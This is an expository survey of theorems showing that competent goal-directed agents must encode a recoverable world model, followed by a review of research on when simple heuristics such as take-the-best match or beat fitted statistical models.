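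The observer needs only the robot's first action under each goal and can look it up in a copy of the policy, so the robot does not have to climb the ramp. Repeating the procedure for every combination of starting state, action and next state yields the whole transition function. The theorem assumes competence on all goals up to depth $n$, but its proof uses only a small family of these either-or goals.

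Suppose the robot is less capable, with a failure rate of 0.5. It may choose the worse alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At $k=7$ the worse alternative succeeds with probability 0.32, less than half of 0.68, so the robot must still leave by the lift. At $k=9$ it must leave by the ramp. It can go either way only at $k=8$, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. The switch therefore comes at 8 or 9, and the observer's estimate is 0.8 or 0.9. The observer can thus estimate the ramp's reliability to within about 0.1, even when the robot may achieve only half the possible success rate.

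### How accurate the recovered model must be

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let $X$ be the number of successes in $m$ attempts, $p$ the true probability of success on each, and $k^*$ the value of $k$ at which the agent switches. Just before the switch the agent bet on at least $k^*$ successes, and at the switch it bet on at most $k^*$. Its failure rate is at most $\delta$, so neither bet can have been too unlikely to come off:

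$$P(X\ge k^*)\ \ge\ \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X\le k^*)\ \ge\ \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

For a perfect agent, the right-hand side is one half, which makes $k^*$ the median number of successes. For $\delta=0.5$, it is one third, so $k^*$ can differ from the median but cannot lie far into either tail. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, places $k^*$ within $\sqrt{mp(1-p)/(1-\delta)}$ of the expected number of successes, $mp$. Dividing this bound by $m$ gives a bound on the error in the estimated probability.

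Each attempt contributes two sub-goals, because the agent has to return to the starting state and take the action, and then the outcome has to be the right one. The first action adds one more, so $m$ attempts require a goal of depth $n = 2m+1$. Write $P_{ss'}(a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ for the observer's estimate. The theorem then states that

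$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Goals of depth 101 allow 50 attempts at a transition. If the transition has probability 0.5, the largest possible error is $\sqrt{0.5/100}$, or about 0.07, for a perfect agent and $\sqrt{0.5/50}$, or 0.10, for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5. The table gives the bound for other depths and failure rates.

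| Goal depth | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the possible success at depth 1,001 has to encode the transition as accurately as a perfect agent at depth 101. Richens and colleagues conclude that for any failure rate $\delta$ below 1, the observer can recover a model of any desired accuracy if the agent's goals are deep enough. The bound also overstates the error for good agents. When $\delta$ is small and the number of attempts $n$ is large, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

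An agent's failure rate can rise as goals get deeper. The delivery robot that always takes the lift has a regret of 0.375 on a single trip to the office. On a goal that requires five successful trips in a row, it achieves $0.625^5$ of the possible success, so its regret is about 0.9. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. Unless such an agent is already optimal, its failure rate will exceed any $\delta$ below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. For these suboptimal agents, the bound therefore applies only up to the depth at which they are still competent, and it cannot guarantee unlimited accuracy.

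Lu and colleagues respond by bounding the error for each transition separately. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on the ramp, the observer can estimate the ramp's reliability, however badly the agent handles the lift. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and another grows with the failure rate on those goals.

### Testing the recovery procedure

Richens and colleagues tried their method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. For each amount of experience, they trained ten agents on different random histories and tested goals with depths from 10 to 600.

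They used a simpler kind of either-or goal, which asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. For example, the delivery robot should choose seven successful climbs in a row (probability 0.21) over one failure (0.20), but one failure over eight successes in a row (0.17). Those two choices alone show that the ramp's success probability is between 0.796 and 0.812.

The average error of the recovered transition probabilities fell with both experience and depth:

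| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every group of agents failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so their worst-case failure rate was 1, a value at which the theorem gives no guarantee. The procedure still recovered the transition function with a small average error whenever the agents' average regret was low. This matters in practice because a real agent will almost always fail at some goals.

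The experiment is weaker evidence about which agents contain models, because these agents were built to have one. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices, so the test shows that it can extract a model known to be there from behavior alone, but not that it would work on an agent that learned without a model.

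The table also suggests that the remaining error came mostly from the agents rather than the procedure. Beyond depth 100, deeper goals made almost no difference. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action give about 100 tries of each, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error at which the results levelled off. The procedure had therefore probably recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

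### Whose model the observer recovers

The theorem measures competence by actual success in the environment, so the recovered probabilities must be close to the environment's true ones. Older results don't guarantee this accuracy. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising some measure of value under some set of beliefs. Those beliefs may be wildly wrong, and Richens and colleagues point out that one could assign beliefs and values even to a policy that picks actions at random.

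The theorem also has a version about the agent's own beliefs. If the agent has a model and its choices are nearly optimal according to that model, the same procedure recovers the model with the same error bound, even if the model is wrong. This version assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot show that agents need one, but it could help someone find out what a particular agent believes.

A transition function also contains less than the causal model that Richens and Everitt recover. Suppose the state includes whether the ramp is wet and whether its warning light is on. The transition function gives the probability of each combination on the next step, but it generally doesn't show whether the water turns on the light or the light affects the water. A robot can plan well for any goal without knowing this, but it needs to know if somebody interferes with the equipment, for example by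 disconnecting the light. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to altered environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

### Agents that choose at random or cannot see the state

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, and few can observe everything that matters. Cifuentes extends the theorem to both cases.

A robot that chooses between the ramp and the lift by tossing a fair coin, whatever the value of $k$, always achieves at least half of the possible success, and the observer learns nothing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore has to assume a failure rate below one half. Under that assumption, the agent must favour the better alternative whenever the two probabilities differ enough. With $\delta=0.2$, for instance, it must do so once the better alternative has a probability above 0.625. The observer looks for the value of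 $k$ at which the agent's preference changes, and ignores the exact probabilities of its choices.

The resulting bound is looser. For a transition with probability 0.5 and 50 attempts, the error could be as large as 0.11 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for one with a failure rate of 0.4, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 in the original theorem. Cifuentes finds this reasonable, because a randomised method can often solve a problem with less understanding. His example is testing whether a large number is prime, where an efficient randomised test relies on much simpler mathematics than the efficient deterministic one.

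His stranger result, about hidden states, is that the same bound holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. A robot with no working sensors can complete ten attempts at the ramp by moving at random for long enough, because the goals have no deadline. Moving at random is an optimal way to carry out these goals. The robot only has to get its first action right, and for that it needs to know how likely the ramp is to work.

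This makes the extension less useful than it appears. The theorem still holds when states are hidden because its goals refer to the true states. The blind robot can therefore achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, a robot to which everything looks the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about its world. He also suspects that the result would fail if slow success counted for less than quick success.

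Cifuentes makes a more solid improvement to the set of tasks. The original proof relies on goals with enormously many alternatives, since "at most 25 successes in 50 attempts" covers every order in which the successes could occur. He shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, a run of successes or a run of failures, as in the experiment. The error then shrinks as $(\log n)/n$ if the agent is deterministic and its failure rate is below one half. An agent can therefore be much less general than the original theorem requires and still encode the transition function.

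### Average performance and bets

The experiment showed that the guarantee on every goal is the least realistic condition in the original theorem. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces it with a limit on average regret and allows the agent to choose at random.

He treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose that an event has a probability of $\tfrac12+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the bet differs from a coin toss, and that the agent backs the less likely side with probability $w$. Its regret on this bet is

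$$w\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

With a margin of 0.25, the fraction is 1 divided by 1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that backs the wrong side 30% of the time then has a regret of 0.2. The same relation limits how often a capable agent can be wrong. If its regret on such a bet is 0.05, it backs the wrong side at most 7.5% of the time. Wrong bets add less regret at smaller margins and none at a margin of zero, so regret gives no information about an agent's view of a fair coin.

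In an environment where the agent sees the true state, Nayebi uses this to recover the transition function. The observer averages the agent's regret over all transitions and all values of $k$. With 10,000 attempts per goal and an average regret of 0.02, his bound on the average error is a little under 0.05. About 0.017 of this comes from the limited number of attempts and would shrink with more of them. The remaining 0.03 comes from the regret, and more attempts would not reduce it. For example, an agent that switches from one alternative to the other a tenth of the range of $k$ too late makes the wrong choice for a tenth of the goals, however many attempts they involve. Limiting only the average regret is a weaker requirement than the original condition, but it leaves an error that deeper goals cannot remove.

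For agents that cannot see the true state, Nayebi drops the navigation goals and has the agent bet directly. Each test specifies a series of actions and a set of possible observations. The agent predicts whether the actions will lead to one of those observations, the actions are carried out, and the agent succeeds if it was right. Low average regret over a collection of tests implies that the agent usually bets on the likelier outcome when the margin is substantial. For example, if half of the tests have a margin of at least 0.25 and the average regret is 0.05, the agent bets on the wrong outcome in at most 15% of those tests on average.

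An agent can bet correctly without knowing the probabilities. A robot should bet that the ramp will work whether its success rate is 60% or 90%, and Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which every such bet has the same right answer. To tell the environments apart, the observer has to let the agent choose between betting on the ramp and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the ramp to a 75% lottery but not to an 85% lottery, the observer can infer a success probability between 0.75 and 0.85. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 0.01. The lotteries serve the same purpose as the varying prices quoted to the fruit grower in the previous section.

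### What the agent has to remember

An agent that cannot see everything may have to rely on what it saw earlier. Suppose the ramp works at least 75% of the time in dry weather and at most 25% of the time after rain. The delivery robot passes a window in the morning and spends the afternoon in a depot without one. The depot looks the same whether or not it has rained, so the robot can place the right bet on the ramp only if its memory differs between dry and rainy days.

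Nayebi calculates how much regret failing to remember would cause. If the robot's memory is the same on dry and wet days, it must bet on success with the same probability $x$ on both. It is wrong with probability $1-x$ on a dry day and $x$ on a wet one. These add up to 1, so the robot is wrong half the time on average, whatever $x$ is. At a margin of 0.25, a robot that makes a mistake with certainty has a regret of 0.67, so the average regret over the two days is at least 0.33.

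An evaluation may contain many pairs of histories, some of which call for the same bet. Nayebi defines the *aliasing mass* as the probability that a randomly drawn pair and test have two properties: the agent's memory treats the two histories as identical, and the right bets on them are opposite, each with at least the stated margin. For an aliasing mass of 0.3 and a margin of 0.25, the agent's average regret must be at least

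$$0.3\times\frac{4\times 0.25}{1+2\times 0.25}\times\frac12 = 0.1.$$

An agent with average regret below 0.1 cannot have merged that many histories. If its regret were 0.02, its aliasing mass could be at most 0.06.

This theorem requires only a coarse state-tracking model, in the sense defined in the background section. The robot has to remember whether it rained, and it has to represent how rain affects the ramp only as far as its bets require. The theorem does not require it to forecast tomorrow's weather.

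*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for ordinary rewards instead of bets. The agent works in one of several environments without being told which. Suppose any good agent passes through the same state in two of these environments, but the actions that are good there in one environment are bad in the other. An agent that does well enough in both must usually reach that state with a different memory in each. This does not yield a transition function either. To recover one, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the agent's memory contains enough to estimate the values of extra goals designed to probe the next step. That assumption supplies much of the predictive knowledge that the theorem extracts.

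### No model-free path to general agents

Under the heading "No model-free path to general agents", Richens and colleagues argue from their theorem that any agent trained to generalise to long tasks must learn a world model, and that the accuracy of this model limits what the agent can do. Engineers have often preferred model-free training to avoid the difficulty of modelling a complicated environment. But if the theorem applies, training the agent is at least as hard as learning the model. Richens and colleagues take this as a reason to build agents with explicit models, which engineers can inspect and use for planning.

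Richens and colleagues also suggest that their recovery procedure could help make AI safer. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on an accurate model of its environment, which people may not know how to build. The procedure would let them extract one from any sufficiently capable agent, even if they cannot access its internal workings. It would work best on agents that are good at long tasks, and those agents cause the most concern. This use remains a proposal for now because the procedure has to query every transition separately, which is easy with 20 states but infeasible in an environment as large as a city. Richens and colleagues leave a scalable version to future work.

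The theorem implies that if model-free training ever produces an agent with the required competence, an observer can recover a transition function from that agent's policy. It does not imply that such training fails. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes this model, not that the agent plans with it. They also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

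The theorem has implications for what is inside the agent, though fewer than its title might suggest. An agent's internal activity produces its policy, so any information in the policy must also be somewhere in the agent. That information could be stored as a compact simulator, a long list of separate answers, or something in between. A simulator becomes more plausible as the number of goals grows, because the list would have to grow too, while the simulator would not. However, none of these proofs includes this argument, which is about storage and learning.

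A sceptic can also object to the tasks. The proof relies on goals that amount to bets on how often a transition will succeed, and the agent's first action shows which side it takes. In the theorems about hidden states, Nayebi makes the betting explicit. It is not very surprising that an agent must know the odds to bet well at every threshold. A defender can reply that these bets belong to a much larger class of ordinary instructions, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer", and that an agent able to follow all instructions of that kind could follow these too. The theorem's importance therefore depends on whether anyone needs or will build an agent with such broad competence. Nayebi accepts this, and writes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states "that are never tested by the goals".

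Richens and colleagues accept that many situations don't require deliberate planning, and that people also handle new tasks with rules of thumb or by analogy with familiar ones. But they claim that an agent's ability to generalise is limited by its ability to learn how the world works, however it makes its decisions. This claim assumes an agent with a wide range of goals, unlike an outfielder who only has to catch balls or a manager who only has to predict which customers will return.

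## The case that simple heuristics can beat fitted models

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) presents evidence of less-is-more effects, in which the simpler rule is also more accurate. This evidence challenges the usual explanation that outfielders, managers and other people who use heuristics give up some accuracy to save effort.

The fitted models in this argument are formulas that predict one unknown quantity from several cues, such as a city's population from facts about the city. They are not world models, because they don't represent the effects of actions. The task is also much narrower than those in the previous section, since it consists of a single judgement on a fixed question, with no later steps.

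### Two rules for comparing two options

The standard method for such judgements is multiple regression, which uses past cases to estimate a weight for each cue and then adds up the weighted cues. In the 1970s the psychologist Robin Dawes and others found that equal weights predicted almost as accurately as the estimated ones, and sometimes more accurately. Distinguished colleagues told Dawes the result was impossible when he presented it at conferences.

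Equal weighting is now called tallying. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, a person counts the cues that favour each and picks the city with more. Tallying ignores how informative each cue is, but it still uses every cue.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed take-the-best, which bases each decision on one cue. In its usual form each cue has the value 1 or 0, where 1 suggests a larger city, and the heuristic has three rules:

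- Search rule: look at the cues in order of their validity.
- Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
- Decision rule: choose the city for which that cue has the value 1.

If the cities are alike on every cue, the person guesses. The validity of cue $i$ is its success rate in past comparisons where it could decide the matter:

$$v_i = \frac{\text{number of correct inferences using cue } i}{\text{number of possible inferences using cue } i}.$$

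Suppose someone knows the populations of ten cities, four of which have a football team in the top league. Having a team is a cue that distinguishes the cities in $4 \times 6 = 24$ pairs. If the city with the team is larger in 21 of them, the cue's validity is $21/24$, or about 0.88. A cue with high validity may still distinguish few pairs. Germany's capital is also its largest city, so being the capital has a validity of 1, but among 83 German cities it distinguishes only 82 of the 3,403 possible pairs. The share of pairs that a cue distinguishes is its discrimination rate.

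*Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) uses two cities with nine cues each to show how to code the data. If the cues are in order of validity, the two heuristics give different answers for these cities.

| Cue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| City B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

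Both cities have the first cue, so take-the-best moves on to the second, which only A has. The search stops there and the answer is A. Tallying gives five points to A and six to B, so the answer is B. Regression favours A only if the regression weights for cues 2 and 9 add up to more than those for cues 3, 4 and 7.

Someone who watched a person use take-the-best for long enough could work out the order of the cues but not their validities, because any validities that gave the same order would lead to the same choices.

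### The contest on 20 data sets

The early tests of tallying were slightly unfair because researchers fitted regression to half of the data and tested it on the other half, but did not treat tallying the same way. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this and added take-the-best. They used 20 data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook. The tasks included judging which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, which of two houses cost more and which of two mammal species slept longer.

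They scored each method twice. In the fitting test, the methods judged the same cases from which they had learned. In the prediction test, they judged cases that they had not seen, a procedure called cross-validation. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages:

| Method | Cues looked up | Correct when fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
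| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Take-the-best with cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression described known cases best but predicted new ones less accurately than both tallying and take-the-best. Its accuracy fell nine percentage points from known to new cases, while each heuristic's fell four. When Gigerenzer's group asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result in advance, they typically expected take-the-best to do five to ten points worse than regression, and none expected it to do better.

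Take-the-best beat regression by three points, a small lead given that guessing would score 50%. The lead is still well outside the margin of error, which was at most 0.4 points for each method in each data set. Results also differed between tasks, which the average does not show. Earlier work had suggested that tallying does well when even the best weighting predicts the outcome only moderately well, when there are no more than ten cases per cue, and when the cues overlap.

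The figure of 2.4 cues counts only those that take-the-best looks up when it makes a decision. To put the cues in order, the learner must first have studied all of them in past cases, so learning the heuristic is not necessarily frugal.

### Neural networks, exemplars and decision trees

Regression can only add cues together, so Chater and colleagues entered take-the-best against methods that can learn more complicated patterns. They used the German city data and four rivals:

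- a small neural network with two hidden units;
- a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar pair of cities in memory and copies its answer;
- the generalized context model, a psychological theory in which every remembered pair has some influence and similar ones have more; and
- C4.5, a program that builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the cues.

The 83 cities gave 6,806 comparisons, counting each pair in both orders. Chater and colleagues trained every method on some of these and tested it on all 6,806. Take-the-best performed best when the training set was small, but the other methods did slightly better when it included most of the comparisons. Gigerenzer and Brighton put the turning point at about 40% of the data. Chater and colleagues were impressed by take-the-best but concluded that all the methods performed so similarly that the task was hardly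 useful for distinguishing them.

The test included the comparisons from which the methods had learned, so a larger training set made more of the test familiar. Suppose a flexible method gets 85% of familiar comparisons right but only 70% of new ones, while a simple rule gets 75% of each. The simple rule predicts new comparisons better, and it wins the test if a fifth of the comparisons are familiar, because the flexible method then scores $0.2 \times 85 + 0.8 \times 70 = 73\%$. With a training set large enough to make four fifths familiar, the flexible method scores 82% and wins, but only because it has already seen the answers to those comparisons.

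In 2006 Henry Brighton repeated the comparison with cross-validation, and take-the-best did better at every sample size. He found the same pattern in most of the 20 data sets. Brighton and Gigerenzer show four of them in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*: city populations, house prices, the biodiversity of Galápagos islands and the lifespans of mammals. In each, take-the-best beat nearest-neighbour and two kinds of decision tree at all or most sample sizes.

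This answers the argument from large samples, at least for data sets of this size. It is a less complete answer to the neural network result. The competing models that Gigerenzer and Brighton plot for the city task include a single-layer network, which they describe as essentially logistic regression, but not one with hidden units like the one Chater and colleagues used.

Brighton also tested a version of take-the-best with a more thorough search rule. On the city task, this version was less accurate than the original and did about as well as the decision trees, so something about the crude way take-the-best orders its cues was improving its accuracy.

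### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a standard piece of statistics, which divides a method's prediction error into three parts:

$$\text{total error} = (\text{bias})^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

If a method learns from many different samples of the same size, its bias is the difference between its average answer and the truth, and its variance measures how much its answers differ from one sample to another. Noise is the randomness in the observations, which no method can remove. A method whose answers are right on average can still be badly wrong on every sample, and a learner usually gets only one sample.

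Gigerenzer and Brighton took London's average temperature on each day of 2000, drew random samples of 30 days and fitted polynomial curves to them. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and each higher degree allows another bend. Curves with more bends fitted the sampled days more closely, but degree 4 was best at predicting new observations.

Nobody knows the true pattern behind London's temperatures, so this test cannot separate bias from variance. For that, they invented a location whose true temperature on day $x$ follows a curve of degree 3, $h(x)$, and added measurement errors of about two degrees Fahrenheit. They again fitted curves to samples of 30 observations. If $y_i(x)$ is the curve from sample $i$, and $\bar y(x)$ is the average of the curves from all $k$ samples, then

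$$(\text{bias})^2 = \sum_x \bigl(\bar y(x)-h(x)\bigr)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_x \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(y_i(x)-\bar y(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Straight lines and curves of degree 2 were biased because they cannot take the shape of $h$. From degree 3 upwards the bias was zero, but the variance kept growing with the degree because the extra bends fitted noise in the sample. Degree 3 had the lowest total error. With 30 observations, degree 2 predicted better than degree 10, despite its bias.

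When take-the-best outperforms its rivals, the reason must be lower variance rather than lower bias, because nearly all of them are flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of choices it can make. It can also do well when the world is more complex than the rule. In the city data, correlations between cues range from −0.25 to 0.54, and take-the-best does well despite ignoring them.

### One environment won and one lost

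To check this explanation, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with the more thorough version from Brighton's tests, which they call greedy. The two differ only in how they order the cues. Suppose the university cue is right in 80% of the pairs it distinguishes, but most large cities have both a university and a football team. Once the football cue has settled the pairs it can, the university cue may be right in only 60% of the rest. Take-the-best ranks the university cue by the 80% figure, while the greedy version uses the 60% figure, called the conditional validity.

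The greedy version takes account of more information, and other researchers had proved that it fits known data better. But it has less data for each estimate, because it judges each later cue only on the pairs that earlier cues left undecided.

Gigerenzer and Brighton tested take-the-best and the greedy version in two artificial environments where they knew the true pattern. The first, called a Guttman environment, was like a set of towns where every town with a hospital also has a school, every town with a school also has a shop, and larger towns always have at least as many of the three as smaller ones. Every cue in such an environment has a validity of 1, and the cues differ only in how many pairs they settle. Take-the-best predicted better than the greedy version here.

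The second was a binary environment, in which the cues were uncorrelated and their validities dropped steeply from one to the next. Take-the-best lost to the greedy version here, even though mathematicians had already shown that take-the-best is unbiased under these conditions.

The difference in both environments came almost entirely from variance rather than bias. Take-the-best had lower variance in the first environment, where it won, and higher variance in the second, where it lost. So a heuristic that can provably represent an environment perfectly may still predict poorly from a small sample. Brighton and Gigerenzer also warn against saying simply that heuristics avoid overfitting (treating accidents of a sample as real patterns), because whether a method overfits also depends on the environment and the amount of data.

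Statisticians had found similar effects elsewhere. The naive Bayes classifier treats its cues as independent even when they obviously are not, yet it often beats methods that model the connections between them. Simple rules are generally expected to have the best chance of beating fitted models when observations are few or noisy, because variance then makes up most of the error.

### Stronger rivals and larger samples

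Critics object that the 1999 contest was too easy because ordinary regression has no protection against overfitting, and statisticians have long had ways to add it. Brighton and Gigerenzer reply that take-the-best also beat decision trees, including C4.5, which prunes its branches to limit overfitting.

The reply leaves out other well-protected rivals. In simulations of the city task cited by Chater and colleagues, Magnus Persson and Peter Juslin tested take-the-best against ridge regression, which keeps the regression weights small, and against a method that compares new cases with remembered ones. All three performed similarly, but both rivals beat take-the-best when data were scarce, which is when a simple rule should have its greatest advantage. Todd and Gigerenzer report that simple heuristics did "nearly as well as" more sophisticated Bayesian methods, so they don't claim that the heuristics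 beat those methods.

The size of the data set also matters. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house-price data. Take-the-best predicted better than ordinary regression after 20 training comparisons and worse after 100. The bias-variance explanation predicts such a reversal, because variance shrinks as data accumulate and bias does not. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that one method's lead may depend on sample size, but they argue that people often have to judge from few observations, as newcomers to a job or a country do. A model that has already learned from other data may also need few examples of the task, which weakens the link between small samples and high variance.

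There is therefore good evidence that, on small, noisy data sets with a fixed question, a rule that uses one cue can match methods that use all of them, and can beat those that overfit the sample. The evidence that ignoring information is the best policy in such cases is much weaker.

### Whether people use these rules

A heuristic could be accurate even if people don't use it. Chater and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found mixed evidence that people use take-the-best. In two studies that Arndt Bröder published in 2000, 28% and 53% of participants made choices that roughly matched take-the-best or a similar rule. But across all participants, choices also depended on cues that take-the-best would not have reached.

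Ben Newell and David Shanks made people pay for each piece of information about two companies before choosing which share to buy. Someone using take-the-best should stop paying as soon as one cue separates the companies. Most participants bought much more information than that, and some bought too little to distinguish the shares and guessed. In a newer study, *Democrats and Republicans choose solar panels in very similar ways*, participants ranked what mattered to them and then chose between solar panels and ordinary electricity. Take-the-best, applied to each person's own ranking, predicted 64% of the choices. Adding up the attributes with equal weights predicted 62%, so the study hardly distinguishes the two strategies.

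Chater and colleagues also doubt that looking up fewer cues makes a rule more psychologically plausible. If the brain retrieves facts one at a time, it can look up two cues faster than eight. If it retrieves them in parallel, as it seems to in vision and speech comprehension, eight may take no longer than two.

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics and choosing among them to suit the task, so they do not claim that everyone always uses take-the-best. This view fits the differences between participants, but it would fit almost any result unless the theory also specifies which heuristic a person will choose. They propose some principles for predicting that choice, such as that a person who has heard of only one of two tennis players can bet on that one, but they say a complete account is still far off.

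The computer contests measured how accurate the rules are, so doubts about whether people use them do not affect the results.

### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

Chater and colleagues argued that the success of take-the-best needs an explanation from probability theory, even if its users never calculate a probability. Similarly, aerodynamics can explain the shape of a bird's wing, although the bird knows no aerodynamics. Parpart and colleagues later supplied such an explanation, which became an objection to the idea that less information can be better.

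They start from ridge regression. Let $y$ be the outcomes of past comparisons, $X$ the differences between the options on each cue, and $w$ the weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\|y-Xw\|^2+\theta\,\|w\|^2.$$

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second penalises large weights. When $\theta$ is zero, this is ordinary regression. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior belief, held before seeing the data, that the weights are close to zero. A larger $\theta$ means a stronger prior, which takes more data to overcome.

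Parpart and colleagues also assume that the learner already knows the direction of each cue, for instance that a higher place in the league never makes a football team less likely to win. As the prior grows stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero. Their ratios also approach one, because the prior is the same for every cue and the data have less influence. A choice between two options depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so in the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the model makes the same choices as tallying.

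A second model links regression to take-the-best. Its prior suppresses what the model learns about connections among the cues, but not about the connection between each cue and the outcome. The model is ordinary regression when it has no prior, and an infinitely strong prior makes it evaluate each cue separately, as the formula for validity does. If the model then chooses using only the cue with the strongest signal, it makes the same choices as take-the-best.

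Each heuristic lies at one end of a scale with ordinary regression at the other. Parpart and colleagues tested both models at many points along the scale on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. A prior of intermediate strength did best in all 20. In the model that leads to tallying, this held for every size of training sample. They conclude that giving uncertain information less weight is better than ignoring it.

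The reason shows up in a small calculation. Suppose that two cues have true weights of 6 and 4. Tallying treats them as equal, so let both have a weight of 5. Each is then wrong by 1, a squared error of 1 however much data there is. Someone else estimates each weight by averaging $n$ observations with a variance of 4. That estimate has no bias and a variance of $4/n$. A third person moves only a fraction $a$ of the way from 5 to the average, which gives an expected squared error of

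$$(1-a)^2 + a^2\cdot\frac{4}{n}.$$

The table shows the error for each person, if the third one chooses the best possible $a$.

| Observations per cue | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Equal weights beat estimated weights when there are fewer than four observations, a less-is-more effect of the kind Dawes found. The best compromise between the two beats both in every row.

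The third person, however, has to know how far to move. The best fraction is $n/(n+4)$ here only because the true weights differ from 5 by exactly 1, which a learner does not know. Someone who always moved halfway would have an error of 1.25 after one observation, worse than equal weights, and 0.31 after 16, worse than the plain estimates. The guarantee that more information never hurts a Bayesian holds only if the prior suits the environment. In the tests on the 20 data sets, one likewise finds the best strength for the prior from the results on the test cases. A learner would have to choose it beforehand, from experience of similar problems or from the same small sample.

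Defenders of heuristics can therefore accept the mathematics and still prefer a fixed rule when they have no good way to set the prior. The two camps also disagree less than they appear to. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite ridge regression as an example of helpful bias. Parpart and colleagues agree that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly suit many real environments, but leave open whether the brain uses something like an intermediate model or falls back on heuristics because such models are too hard to compute.

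They also found that when the direction of every cue was known in advance, the version closest to ordinary regression beat tallying. This changes the interpretation of the older contests, where the methods had to learn the directions from the data and regression could get some of them wrong. Its poor results may therefore come partly from mistakes about whether a cue counts for or against an option, rather than from needlessly estimating precise weights.

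### An argument from uncertain reliability

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tries to show that stopping early can be the best policy even for a Bayesian with unlimited computing power. The argument uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy. Among other things, this quantity falls when the agent expects to learn about the state of the world.

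Bogdan adds uncertainty about how reliable the agent's own evidence is. The agent then learns something about the world from each new cue, but also moves towards a firmer view of its own reliability. Bogdan counts the first effect as a gain and the second as a loss. The most valid cues come first, so the gain from each further cue tends to fall, and the agent should stop when the expected loss from the next cue exceeds the expected gain. Bogdan proves that the agent reaches this point after a finite number of cues if it is uncertain enough about its reliability. Under a stronger condition, the resulting policy makes the same choices as take-the-best.

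The argument depends mostly on the cost term. An ordinary Bayesian would regard learning about the reliability of evidence as useful, or at worst useless, and would have no reason to stop. Bogdan accepts that Bayesian models with uncertain reliability do not generally produce heuristics without this term. In a simple version with yes-or-no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was the best policy in only 40 of the 1,875 combinations of settings Bogdan tried, mostly where the first cue was almost perfect and the rest were close to useless. The range of such settings is wider in the version with continuous quantities.

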